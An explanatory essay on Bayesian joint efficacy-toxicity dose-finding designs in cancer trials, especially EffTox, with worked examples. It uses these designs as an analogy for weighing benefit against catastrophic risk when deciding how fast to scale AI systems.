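# Joint efficacy-toxicity dose-finding designs as models for weighing benefit against risk in AI scaling

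## Why would a trial choose a dose by benefit as well as harm?

In a joint efficacy-toxicity design, researchers running an early drug trial choose each dose based on both how likely patients are to respond and how likely the drug is to harm them. Most early cancer trials consider only harm. They raise the dose until too many patients suffer serious side effects, then lower it. The best-known joint design is EffTox, which the statisticians Peter Thall and John Cook published in 2004. It ranks doses by the trade-off each one offers between response and harm. People deciding whether to build a more capable AI model face a roughly similar choice, since the next model may bring large benefits and may also do great damage. Whether the drug designs can guide that choice depends partly on what problem they solved for drugs.

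### The highest tolerated dose

A phase I trial is usually the first test of a new drug in people. For most drugs the volunteers are healthy. Cancer drugs are too toxic for that, so researchers enrol cancer patients who have not responded to standard treatment, as *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* explains. Thall (2012), in *Bayesian Adaptive Dose-Finding Based on Efficacy and Toxicity*, puts the usual size of the trials at 12 to 30 patients, who enter in cohorts of one to three. Everyone in a cohort gets the same dose before researchers decide on the next one. Researchers raise the dose in small steps because they fear overdosing someone. If the subjects were animals, researchers would learn far more by spreading them across all the doses at random.

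Before the trial starts, the investigators list the side effects severe enough to count against a dose. A patient who suffers any of them has had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), which is recorded as yes or no for each patient. The investigators may also set a target toxicity rate, typically from 20% to 33% according to *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials*. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is then the highest dose whose probability of DLT is at or below the target.

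Trials most commonly look for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) with the "3+3" algorithm, which Thall (2025) lays out step by step in *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials*. Three patients get a new dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), the next three get the next dose up. If one does, three more get the same dose. If two or more of the three or six patients at a dose have a DLT, the investigators call that dose too toxic and name the one below it the MTD. The continual reassessment method, a more statistical alternative, re-estimates the curve of toxicity against dose after every cohort and gives the next cohort the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is closest to the target.

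Neither procedure uses data on whether tumours shrank, so a conventional phase I trial will still produce a recommended dose even if no patient responds at any dose.

### When more drug stops helping

Choosing the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) made sense for chemotherapy. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) traces the practice to drugs whose effect rose steeply with dose and to patients who would accept a great deal of toxicity because they had no good alternative. If more drug reliably kills more of the tumour, toxicity can stand in for efficacy. Jiménez and Tighiouart (2022), in *A Bayesian Design for Dual-Agent Dose Optimization with Targeted Therapies*, state that if toxicity and efficacy both rise with dose, the dose with the best balance between them must be the MTD.

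Strictly, that also requires efficacy to rise enough to justify the added toxicity. A dose that raises the response rate from 30% to 31% and the DLT rate from 5% to 30% satisfies the assumption as written, but hardly anyone would choose it.

Thall uses an example to show how much a toxicity-only trial depends on this assumption. With a target toxicity rate of 25%, the continual reassessment method treats a dose with a 40% chance of toxicity as better than one with a 5% chance, because 40% is closer to the target. That ranking is reasonable only if the more toxic dose probably works better, which nobody has checked. The 25% target also assumes some benefit, since no doctor would seriously harm a quarter of patients with a drug that did nothing. A toxicity-only trial therefore relies on a view about benefit that is never written down or tested.

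For many newer drugs, the benefit does not keep rising with the dose. Targeted therapies act on a particular molecular pathway in the cancer, and a dose well below the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) may work about as well as the MTD. As the dose increases, the response rate can level off, or it can rise and then fall in what *A flexible design for advanced Phase I/II clinical trials* calls an umbrella shape, while toxicity does not fall again at higher doses. *Drug Development in Non-Oncogene-Addicted Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* notes that investigators cannot find an MTD in some trials of targeted drugs and immunotherapies. Patients also take many of these drugs for months or years, so a mild but constant side effect may make them stop, even though it would never count as a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT).

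Suppose a trial tests five doses with a target toxicity rate of 0.30. The numbers below are invented. The last three columns show three ways the response rate might vary with dose, all with the same toxicity rates.

| Dose | Probability of DLT | Response, if it keeps rising | Response, if it levels off | Response, if it falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
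| 3 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

Investigators who count only toxicity use the second column, so their MTD is dose 4 whichever response column is true. If response keeps rising, dose 4 is defensible because it brings 15 more responses per hundred patients than dose 3, with 10 more DLTs. If response falls, dose 4 is a mistake, because dose 2 produces 50 responses per hundred instead of 20, and 10 DLTs instead of 28. Anyone who looked at the response data would see this without needing a theory of how to weigh benefit against harm.

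The levelling-off column does need an exchange rate between responses and DLTs. Going from dose 2 to dose 4 produces 3 more responses per hundred patients, but also 18 more DLTs. Some patients would accept that trade, bad as it looks, if a response meant cure of an otherwise fatal cancer and a DLT meant a bad week in hospital. More data on the two rates would not settle the matter, because somebody still has to decide how many DLTs a response is worth.

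### Carrying the wrong dose forward

In the conventional sequence, investigators choose the MTD in phase I, give that dose to new patients in phase II to see whether enough of them respond, and compare the drug with standard treatment in a large randomised trial in phase III. Efficacy therefore matters only after they have chosen the dose. Doctors nearly always record responses in phase I, as Thall pointed out in 2012, but leave them out of the dose decision. The chosen dose can be too high or too low. If a few patients have toxic reactions by chance, investigators may set the MTD too low, and if the drug then fails in phase II, nobody may ever try the higher dose that would have worked and been acceptably safe.

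*Early phase clinical trials in oncology* (Jaki, Burdon and colleagues, 2023) describes several cases. In a liver cancer trial, none of the 12 phase I patients had a DLT, so the investigators declared the top dose, 0.75 mg/kg, to be the MTD and planned to treat 31 more people at it. Two of them developed a severe shortage of platelets. By the time the investigators cut the dose to 0.60 mg/kg, 16 patients had already started treatment, and only four more started at the new dose. For fulvestrant, a breast cancer drug, the dose first chosen was too low. Regulators approved it at 250 mg a month after two phase III trials at that dose. In a later phase III trial, 500 mg held the disease off for longer, and the recommended dose doubled.

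Thall adds two more examples, both from trials that used the 3+3 algorithm. One trial chose 45 mg a day for the leukaemia drug ponatinib. That dose proved unsafe, and patients now drop to 15 mg once tests show the disease has receded far enough. The other trial tested the lung cancer antibody onartuzumab and chose a dose with a low response rate.

The liver cancer trial, and probably the ponatinib one, went wrong because a toxicity rate cannot be estimated well from a few patients, and counting responses as well would not have fixed that. Onartuzumab and fulvestrant are better evidence for the joint approach, because the investigators chose a dose without learning enough about how response varied with it. Even so, Thall claims only that a joint design might have avoided the onartuzumab error, and Jaki and colleagues are about as cautious about fulvestrant.

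A combined phase I/II trial addresses both questions in one study. But many trials with this label run an ordinary toxicity-only phase I and then add a larger group of patients at the MTD, as the liver cancer trial did. That may save time, but it doesn't improve the choice of dose. In a joint design, investigators record both toxicity and efficacy for every patient and use both to choose the next cohort's dose and the final one. The Matchpoint trial, which Jaki and colleagues also describe, used EffTox to find a dose of ponatinib to give alongside chemotherapy in an advanced form of chronic leukaemia. The investigators enrolled 17 patients, chose among four doses, and recommended 30 mg a day, which was also the starting dose.

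Choosing a dose by both benefit and harm takes much more statistical planning, and each decision may have to wait because responses usually take longer to show than side effects. There are also other remedies. The FDA recommends comparing several doses in a randomised trial before approval. Thall, who has spent much of his career on joint designs, now argues for randomising in small early trials if the investigators have no compelling reason to think that toxicity or response must rise with dose, and if they have rules for dropping a dose that proves too toxic. If they do have such a reason, he thinks choosing doses step by step may work better.

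In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials that cites the Thall and Cook design as a way to find the best dose. But Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, complains that most of the draft's practical detail is about toxicity-only designs, which can find the dose with the best balance of benefit and risk only by luck.

### Prior and posterior

These trials must estimate probabilities from a few dozen patients at most, and the joint designs that Thall reviewed in 2012 all use Bayesian methods to do it. The investigators start with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible value of, say, the response rate is before the trial has any data. They then use Bayes' theorem to combine the prior with the results. This gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each value is after the results are included.

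For yes-or-no outcomes, a beta(*a*, *b*) prior acts like *a* earlier successes and *b* earlier failures. After *X* responses in *n* patients, the posterior is beta(*a* + *X*, *b* + *n* − *X*), with mean (*a* + *X*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). In an example from Thall, the prior is beta(0.5, 0.5), which carries as much weight as one patient. Eight responses in 20 patients then give a posterior mean of 8.5/21, or about 0.405, and a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 0.21 and 0.62.

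A strong prior can outweigh the data. Suppose an investigator starts with a beta(80, 20) prior, which is equivalent to having already seen 80 responses in 100 patients. If none of the 20 real patients then responds, the investigator would still estimate a response rate of 67%. With a weak prior, the estimate reflects how uncertain the results of a small trial are. If one of six patients has a dose-limiting toxicity at the supposed maximum tolerated dose, Thall calculates that the true toxicity rate could be anywhere from 1% to 51%.

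### Scaling steps and pacing

A scaling step is one decision to train or use a more capable AI model than the last. Developers take these steps in sequence and can learn from each model before building the next, which makes dose escalation a tempting comparison. The steps may start to come much faster, because AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think this could compress years of progress into months or less. The same steps might bring medical cures forward by years or decades and also leave humans unable to control the systems they had built.

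Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast the most advanced AI models become more capable. The term spread with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, who asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported at the time that they did not ask any company to slow down now. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause because pacing means choosing a speed, which can go up as well as down. He also notes that nobody has settled what pacing would involve in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the aim as a "balanced rate" that keeps AI safe while still achieving its benefits.

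One possible rule is to judge each step by its risk alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, gives the example of a law that limits each company to less than a 1% existential risk per month, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This risk ceiling looks a lot like a target toxicity rate, and it shares the oddity Thall noticed, in that the limit depends on the expected benefit. The group started from a guess at how far regulation could cut the danger while the United States stayed ahead of China, so the 1% limit already reflects the value of staying ahead.

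The other answer is to weigh the risk and benefit of a step openly, as a joint design does for a dose. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a single AI company, gives an example of the figures that might be weighed. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measured data, one slower path cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan reports both figures but does not convert one into the other. Few people would hesitate over that trade, but they might if the risk fell much less and customers lost more. The two figures alone would not settle that choice, just as the levelling-off column does not settle the choice of dose for a doctor.

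## How does EffTox choose the next dose?

Investigators who count responses as well as toxicities need a rule that uses both to choose the next cohort's dose. Thall and Cook, who introduced EffTox in *Dose-Finding Based on Efficacy–Toxicity Trade-Offs* (2004), note that Gooley and colleagues were perhaps the first to work with two dose-outcome curves at once, in 1994. Gooley and colleagues were planning a bone marrow transplant trial in which changing the dose to lower the risk of one complication raised the risk of another. They tested their candidate rules on simulated patients, as designers of such trials now do routinely.

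### Why an earlier rule stayed at low doses

Thall and Russell proposed a Bayesian rule in *A strategy for dose finding and safety monitoring* (1998). Each patient has one of three outcomes: response, toxicity or neither. Physicians set a minimum acceptable response rate and a maximum acceptable toxicity rate. After every cohort, the investigators keep the doses that still have a reasonable chance of meeting both limits, then choose the one most likely to beat the minimum response rate.

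But this last step gives a dose no credit for beating the minimum response rate by a wide margin. Suppose the minimum is 50%, and 15 of 21 patients have responded at the current dose. Nobody has tried the next dose up, but the model predicts an 80% response rate there, with about as much confidence as five patients' data would give. Under a uniform prior, the current dose's response rate has a 97% probability of exceeding 50%. The next dose has a 94% probability, so the investigators stay at the current dose, even if both doses are safe and the higher one probably works better. Thall and Cook found that the rule often failed to move to higher doses when every dose was safe and the higher ones were much more effective. A 1999 amendment settled near-ties in favour of the dose more likely to be safe, which would usually be the lower one.

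The probability model behind the rule made matters worse. Write πE and πT for the probabilities of response and toxicity, and x for the dose on a logarithmic scale. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, log[π/(1 − π)]. Thall and Russell assumed:

logit(πT) = μ + βx

logit(πE + πT) = μ + α + βx

Both lines have the same slope, β, so if a higher dose multiplies the odds of either event by ten, it must also multiply the odds of toxicity by ten. In one scenario that Thall and Cook simulated, the chance of either event rises from 6% at the lowest dose to 85% at the highest, which multiplies the odds by about 89. Toxicity rises only from 1% to 5%, which multiplies its odds by about five. No single slope can fit both, and one steep enough to match the rise in responses would greatly overstate toxicity at the top doses. Thall and Russell's rule picked the best dose in only 9% of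 that scenario's simulated trials.

The scenario came from a real trial of a clot-dissolving drug for stroke. The trial had begun under the older rule, but its safety monitoring board approved a switch to EffTox partway through, after seeing the simulations.

For a stem cell transplant trial in 2002, Braun chose the dose whose estimated probabilities of toxicity and disease progression were closest to a fixed target pair. As in the continual reassessment method, a dose that beats the target may score worse than one that matches it, unless the target is a guaranteed response with no toxicity. Thall and Cook say the greatest difference between their method and these earlier methods is that theirs uses explicit trade-offs between response and toxicity.

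### The probability model

EffTox starts by recoding the doses. The investigators take the logarithm of each dose and subtract the average of those logarithms:

x = log(dose) − average log(dose)

The Matchpoint trial of ponatinib had daily doses equivalent to 7.5, 15, 30 and 45 mg, which give x values of −0.97, −0.27, 0.42 and 0.82. Doubling the dose always adds the same amount to x, and zero falls in the middle of the range.

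Toxicity and response then each get their own curve:

logit(πT) = μT + βT·x

logit(πE) = μE + βE1·x + βE2·x²

The toxicity curve cannot change direction as the dose increases. If the investigators know that toxicity rises with dose, they require βT to be positive; otherwise, they can leave its sign open. *Adaptive Dose Selection Using Efficacy-Toxicity Trade-Offs* (Thall, Cook and Estey, 2006) describes a transplant trial in which "toxicity" included serious infections, which seemed to become less common at higher doses of the drug. The response curve has a squared term, so response can rise and then flatten or fall, as it may with targeted drugs.

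Some patients both respond and suffer toxicity, so the model also needs to say how often the two go together. A sixth parameter, ψ, does this through an adjustment A:

A = πE(1 − πE) · πT(1 − πT) · (e^ψ − 1)/(e^ψ + 1)

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Response and toxicity | πE·πT + A |
| Response only | πE(1 − πT) − A |
| Toxicity only | (1 − πE)πT − A |
| Neither | (1 − πE)(1 − πT) + A |

When ψ is zero, A is zero and the two events are independent. A positive ψ means that patients who respond are more likely than others to have toxicity, and a negative ψ means they are less likely. The adjustment leaves the overall rates πE and πT unchanged, and its size is fairly limited. With a 50% response rate and a 30% toxicity rate, independence puts 15% of patients in the "both" group, and changing ψ can only move that figure within a range of about 10% to 20%. The model therefore could not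 represent a drug that harmed only the patients it helped, which would put 30% in that group.

Because of ψ, the next dose depends on which events occurred in the same patient, as well as on the total numbers of responses and toxicities. Brock, Billingham and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial*, point out that two cohorts can lead to different doses even if each has one response and one toxicity, depending on whether one patient had both events or two patients had one each.

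When a patient cannot count as having both events, as in the stroke trial, Thall and Cook use a four-parameter model instead. It has separate slopes for toxicity and for response among patients without toxicity, unlike the 1998 model, which uses the same slope for both.

### Turning a doctor's expectations into a prior

Six parameters are a lot to estimate from perhaps 30 patients, so early decisions depend heavily on the prior. Few doctors could say what value they expect βE2 to have. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) note in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* that a coefficient means something different in each kind of regression model. But a doctor can say what response rate to expect at 30 mg.

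EffTox therefore requires expected response and toxicity rates at every dose. The Matchpoint clinicians expected response rates of 20%, 30%, 50% and 60% at the four doses, with toxicity rates of 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 25%. The statistician also chooses how uncertain each of those eight figures should be, which makes sixteen numbers to match. Each of the six model parameters has a normal prior with a mean and a standard deviation, so there are twelve numbers to find. A computer uses least squares to search for the twelve that most closely reproduce the sixteen.

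Thall and Cook limited each expected rate to the weight of about two patients so that the prior wouldn't outweigh the patients' outcomes. In Matchpoint, Brock and colleagues used a weight of 1.3 patients. But if the prior is too weak, with very large standard deviations, most of the prior probability for each rate lies near 0% and 100%, and Thall and colleagues warn that such a design is very likely to behave badly.

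### Two limits and the burden of proof

Before ranking any doses, the investigators ask which ones they may still use. A dose is admissible if it meets both of these criteria, given the data so far:

Pr(πE > minimum response rate) > pE

Pr(πT < maximum toxicity rate) > pT

The physicians supply the two rates, which differ greatly between diseases, and the statistician adjusts the cutoffs pE and pT by simulating the trial.

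| Trial | Minimum response rate | Maximum toxicity rate | pE, pT | Most patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute stroke | 50% | 10% | 0.10, 0.10 | 72 |
| Graft-versus-host disease | 20% | 40% | 0.10, 0.10 | 36 |
| Relapsed acute leukaemia | 20% | 50% | 0.10, 0.10 | 36 |
| Myeloma, with transplant | 15% | 20% | 0.10, 0.10 | 60 |
| Matchpoint | 45% | 40% | 0.03, 0.05 | 30 |

The leukaemia limit looks very high, because toxicity meant death or a life-threatening reaction with symptoms within 35 days. Standard treatment gave these patients about a 10% chance of remission, and they typically lived for six to nine months. Thall and colleagues set the minimum response rate at 20% because they wanted to at least double that chance.

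With a cutoff of 0.10, a dose stays admissible as long as there is more than a 10% chance that its toxicity rate is acceptable. The rule therefore excludes a dose for toxicity only when the probability that it is too toxic reaches 90%, so a dose that is 80% likely to be too toxic remains available.

Small trials make it hard to require proof that a dose is safe before using it. Take a single dose with a maximum toxicity rate of 40%, and start from a uniform prior. If two of three patients have toxicity, there is still an 18% chance that the true rate is below 40%, so the dose remains available. If all three do, the chance falls to under 3% and the dose is ruled out. Suppose investigators instead had to be 90% sure that the dose was safe before using it. An untried dose would start at 40%, so they could never treat the first patient, and even three patients without toxicity would raise the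 probability only to 87%. EffTox shares information between doses, so its figures differ, but Thall and colleagues report the same problem. With cutoffs of 0.90 or 0.95, investigators in almost every trial would quickly conclude that no dose is acceptable. Thall and colleagues suggest trying values from 0.05 to 0.20.

Matchpoint used a toxicity cutoff of 0.05. Brock and colleagues calculated that if all three patients in the first cohort had toxicity at the starting dose of 30 mg, the probability that the true toxicity rate was below 40% would be 0.051, so the dose would barely remain admissible. They argue that three patients tell you very little. One standard 95% confidence interval for three toxicities in three patients reaches down to 29%, which would be an acceptable rate. That argument seems fair for people with a rapidly fatal leukaemia, for whom too little drug is also dangerous,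 but it would be much harder to make to healthy volunteers.

### From one cohort to the next

Desirability is a single score for each dose that rises with the estimated response rate and falls with the estimated toxicity rate. The trade-off between the two rates is set before the trial. The procedure in the 2004 paper uses this score as follows.

1. The physician picks a starting dose, and the first cohort receives it.
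2. When the cohort's outcomes are in, the investigators update the estimates for every dose, including the ones nobody has tried.
3. They set aside each dose that fails either criterion. The lowest untried dose above the starting dose has to pass only the toxicity criterion.
4. They give the next cohort the most desirable admissible dose, but never jump over an untried dose on the way up.
5. If no dose is admissible, they stop the trial and recommend none.
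6. If the trial runs to its full size, they recommend the most desirable dose that is still admissible.

The starting dose need not be the lowest. Thall and colleagues found that physicians often chose to start at their lowest dose, then said they would add lower doses and begin again if it proved too toxic. The statisticians now ask for those lower doses at the outset. Matchpoint started at the third of its four doses, the lowest that the clinicians expected to work well enough.

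Step 3 exempts the lowest untried dose from the efficacy test, an exception that Thall and Cook say looks subtle but has a large effect. Without it, if patients have responded poorly at the doses tried so far, the model may predict a poor response at the next dose up as well, and the efficacy test would rule that dose out before anyone had received it. The trial could then end without discovering that the higher dose worked. The toxicity test still applies to the exempted dose, which protects the first patients to receive it. A cohort receives the dose only if it is also the most desirable one available.

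Brock (2019) gives all the numbers behind one decision in *trialr*, a paper on software for running these designs. The trial has five doses, a minimum response rate of 50%, a maximum toxicity rate of 30% and cutoffs of 0.10. Three patients have had dose 1, with no responses, and three have had dose 2, with one response. None of the six has had toxicity.

| Dose | Estimated response | Estimated toxicity | Probability that response exceeds 50% | Probability that toxicity is below 30% | Desirability | Decision |
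|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | under 1% | 0.003 | 0.997 | −0.911 | Fails on response |
| 2 | 27% | under 1% | 0.130 | 1.000 | −0.466 | Admissible |
| 3 | 73% | 1% | 0.798 | 0.988 | 0.434 | Next cohort |
| 4 | 87% | 5% | 0.911 | 0.940 | 0.648 | Would skip dose 3 |
| 5 | 91% | 12% | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.637 | Would skip doses 3 and 4 |

EffTox rules out dose 1 because there is almost no chance that half of patients would respond to it. Dose 2 narrowly qualifies. Doses 4 and 5 have the best scores, but dose 3 is next because no patient has received it yet.

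The 73% estimate for dose 3 is somewhat doubtful, since only one of the six patients so far has responded. The prior estimate was 60%. It rose after no patients responded at dose 1 and one responded at dose 2, presumably because those results suggested a steep curve. Any design that moves to an untried dose has to extrapolate, as Thall and colleagues acknowledge, and the ban on skipping doses limits how far a bad extrapolation can move the trial in one step. Brock also calculated that dose 5 currently has a 70% probability of being the best of the five. After three more patients, that probability could be as low as 6% or as high as 79%, and three of the twenty possible sets of outcomes would stop the trial.

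### When the rules collide

Thall and colleagues made up a complete run of the leukaemia trial to show how the rules work together. The third cohort gets dose 3, and all three patients respond, one with toxicity. Dose 4 now has the highest desirability, so the fourth cohort gets it. All three of those patients respond, but all three also have toxicity. The estimates then look like this:

| Dose | Estimated response | Estimated toxicity | Desirability |
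|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 22% | −0.357 |
| 2 | 27% | 40% | −0.292 |
| 3 | 68% | 56% | −0.255 |
| 4 | 87% | 66% | −0.366 |

The fifth cohort goes back to dose 3. That dose's estimated toxicity rate is 56%, above the trial's maximum of 50%, but EffTox still allows it because there is more than a 10% chance that the true rate is below 50%. Dose 2 is under the limit but less desirable, because so few patients are likely to respond to it. Patients can therefore receive a dose whose estimated toxicity rate is above the maximum.

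The rules can also keep a trial from moving to the most desirable dose. By 2006 Thall and colleagues had extended the ban on skipping untried doses to moves down as well as up. Brock and colleagues discovered the problem this could cause when they first set both Matchpoint cutoffs at 0.05. After three toxicities in three patients at dose 3, the most desirable dose was dose 1, but the trial had to try dose 2 first. Dose 2 was inadmissible because it had only a 3.7% chance of beating the minimum response rate. The 2004 procedure's exception for untried doses would not have helped, since it applies only above the starting dose. The investigators could either give dose 3 to more patients or stop. Which of these the software recommended depended on whether it calculated the 0.051 probability for dose 3 as slightly above or below 0.05.

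They lowered pE to 0.03, which let the trial move down to dose 2. Even then, if none of the three patients at dose 2 had a response or toxicity, the design would send the next cohort back to dose 3, where every patient so far had been harmed. Brock and colleagues found strange recommendations like this by listing the recommended dose for every possible set of outcomes in the next cohort or two, and they advise other investigators to do the same before their trials begin.

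Brock and colleagues also found that the same data could produce different recommendations, because the software can only approximate the six-dimensional integral needed to update the six parameters. For example, when one patient at dose 3 responded, one had toxicity and one had neither, the program sometimes recommended dose 3 for the next cohort and sometimes dose 4. More computing would have reduced the inconsistency, but they thought it was useful because it showed that the data did not favour either dose. They ran the calculation several times and, when the answers differed, consulted the independent clinicians and statisticians on the trial's steering committee.

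### A trade-off inside hard limits

EffTox limits how much toxicity a higher response rate can justify. In the graft-versus-host disease trial, the physicians said that a 100% chance of response with a 60% risk of toxicity would be exactly as desirable as a 15% chance of response with no toxicity. Neither would have been acceptable, because the trial set a maximum toxicity rate of 40% and a minimum response rate of 20%. EffTox excludes a dose only when there is enough evidence that it violates one of these limits, and it uses the physicians' trade-off only to compare the doses that remain.

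Hall, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty*, call the admissibility criteria ad hoc. Standard decision theory would score every option with one function, and a dose that was far too toxic would be rejected because of its very low score. EffTox makes the decision in two stages, and Hall and colleagues argue that the criteria exist partly to compensate for a score that is too simple. When there is little evidence, the criteria may also fail to exclude doses that already look quite toxic.

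They also object that desirability depends only on the average estimates for each dose, not on their uncertainty. Two doses with the same estimated toxicity rate and an estimated response rate of 50% get the same score, even if one estimate comes from a hundred patients and the other from almost none. Uncertainty affects the choice only through the admissibility criteria, where a more uncertain estimate makes a dose more likely to remain admissible. The ban on skipping doses offsets this a little, because an untried dose can't be chosen until those before it have been tried.

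Hall and colleagues propose a scoring function that penalises a dose more steeply once its response falls below a reference level or its toxicity rises above one. This lets them drop the separate limits on individual doses. They still forbid skipping untried doses when raising the dose, in case the model is wrong early on. They also keep a separate rule for stopping the whole trial, because they thought building that decision into the score would be too difficult.

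## How is the trade-off contour set?

EffTox ranks doses by a desirability score, which depends on a trade-off contour that the trial's physicians help to draw before the first patient enrols. The contour joins points that the physicians consider equally desirable on a graph with the response rate along the bottom and the toxicity rate up the side. The best point is the bottom right corner, where every patient responds and none has toxicity, and contours closer to that corner have higher scores.

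### Three questions for the physician

Thall and Cook build the first contour from three points. To get them, the statistician asks the physician:

1. If toxicity were impossible, what is the lowest response rate you would want?
2. If every patient were certain to respond, what is the highest toxicity rate you would accept?
3. What pair of rates between those two extremes would be just as desirable?

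In the graft-versus-host disease trial, the physicians answered 15% and 60% to the first two questions, and chose a 25% response rate with 30% toxicity for the third. The second question had to change for the stroke trial because a patient with toxicity could not also count as a responder. The physician instead had to imagine a drug that left every patient with either response or toxicity, and chose 84% response with 16% toxicity.

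The statistician plots each answer as the physician gives it, and physicians usually change some answers once they see the curve. The two extreme points describe imaginary drugs, which may make the questions about them hard to answer. By 2006 Thall and colleagues were asking for the middle point first. In the Matchpoint trial, Brock and colleagues avoided the extremes by agreeing on three points away from the edges of the graph that they considered about equally desirable. They then calculated that the curve through these points met the edges at 39.6% response and 67.9% toxicity, which they rounded to 40% and 70%.

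These answers are separate from the expected rates that go into the prior, because the contour describes what the physician would like to achieve. If the two were confused, a physician with low hopes for a drug could lower the standard for it.

### How the answers differ between diseases

| | Acute stroke | Graft-versus-host disease |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Blood flow restored at 24 hours, without toxicity | Disease less severe by at least one grade |
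| Toxicity | Bleeding in the skull with symptoms, another severe reaction, or death within 48 hours | Infection that antibiotics cannot resolve, or death, within two weeks |
| Point with no toxicity | 45% response | 15% response |
| Middle point | 55% response, 10% toxicity | 25% response, 30% toxicity |
| Point at the other end | 84% response, 16% toxicity | 100% response, 60% toxicity |

On both contours, moving from the first point to the middle one adds 10 responses per hundred patients. In exchange, the stroke physician would accept 10 more toxicities, and the transplant physicians would accept 30. A drug with a 60% response rate and 30% toxicity would score well in the transplant trial but very badly in the stroke trial, because no point on the stroke contour has more than 16% toxicity.

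Death counts as toxicity in both trials, so a milder definition of harm does not obviously explain the gap. The transplant patients had a dangerous disease that steroids had already failed to control. Thall and colleagues argue more generally that, in leukaemia, it is reasonable to accept much more toxicity from an experimental treatment if standard treatment is very unlikely to work.

The toxicity doctors regard as normal also varies with the disease, so a contour set for one disease is of little use for another. Leukaemia starts in the bone marrow, so chemotherapy that works against it has to damage healthy marrow too. Doctors therefore see infections from low white blood cell counts as unremarkable in leukaemia patients, but would find the same rate of infection unacceptable in patients with lung or breast cancer.

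### From three points to a score

The statistician now needs a curve through the three points and a score for every point that is not on it. In 2004 Thall and Cook used this curve:

πT = a + b/πE + c/πE²

A computer fits *a*, *b* and *c* to the physician's points. For graft-versus-host disease, they are about 0.691, −0.089 and −0.002, so a 50% response rate with 50% toxicity lies on the contour.

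Toxicity has to keep rising with the response rate along the contour, because more responses at the same toxicity must always be an improvement. The trial's two admissibility limits therefore could not serve as a contour. They form a rectangle with a flat top, so at 40% toxicity, a 20% response rate would be rated as good as a 100% response rate.

To score a dose, draw a straight line from its point on the graph to the best corner, extending the line backwards if necessary, and find where it crosses the contour. Then:

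desirability = (distance from the crossing to the corner) / (distance from the dose to the corner) − 1

In the transplant trial, a dose with 50% response and 20% toxicity would have a desirability of 0.5. The line from the ideal point (100% response and no toxicity) through this dose crosses the contour at the physicians' middle point, 25% response and 30% toxicity. The crossing is 0.81 from the ideal point and the dose is 0.54 from it, so the desirability is 0.81/0.54 − 1. Any dose on the contour scores zero, and a dose beyond it has a negative score.

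Cook (2006), in *Efficacy-Toxicity trade-offs based on Lp norms*, replaced this method because the curve was not flexible enough and there was no simple formula for a dose's score. The old curve also did not always pass exactly through the three points. Write E* for the lowest response rate wanted when there is no toxicity, and T* for the highest toxicity rate accepted when response is certain. The new score is:

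desirability = 1 − [((1 − πE)/(1 − E*))^p + (πT/T*)^p]^(1/p)

The first fraction is how far the response rate falls short of 100%, as a share of the largest shortfall the physician would accept. The second is the toxicity rate as a share of the highest acceptable rate. The exponent *p* controls how the two combine. When *p* is 1, they add up, and the contours are straight lines. When *p* is 2, the combined value is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the contours are parts of ellipses. As *p* gets very large, only the bigger fraction matters, and the contours approach rectangles.

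The physician's middle point determines *p*. The formula must give that point a desirability of zero, so the two fractions, each raised to the power *p*, must add to 1. Their sum is 2 when *p* is zero and falls steadily towards zero as *p* increases, so exactly one value of *p* makes the sum 1.

Hall and colleagues considered EffTox for a trial in multiple myeloma. They and their clinicians chose three points for the contour: 40% response with no toxicity, 100% response with 50% toxicity, and 60% response with 40% toxicity. The fractions for the third point are 0.4/0.6 and 0.4/0.5, which give *p* ≈ 2.27.

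Three invented doses illustrate the calculation. Dose A has a 50% response rate and 10% toxicity, dose B has 70% and 30%, and dose C has 75% and 45%. For B, the fractions are 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for efficacy and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for toxicity. Raised to the power 2.27, they add up to 0.52. The 2.27th root of that sum is 0.75, and subtracting it from 1 gives B a desirability of 0.25. The same steps give 0.15 for A and 0.03 for C, so B ranks first and C last.

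### When a flat contour stops escalation

Small changes to the three points can make a trial perform badly. Thall, Herrick and colleagues (2014), in *Effective sample size for computing prior hyperparameters*, reported that EffTox's performance is very sensitive to the contour's shape, and gave guidelines for choosing it, using a trial in advanced prostate cancer as their example. The EffTox software tutorial from MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, shows what went wrong with a contour in a prostate cancer trial.

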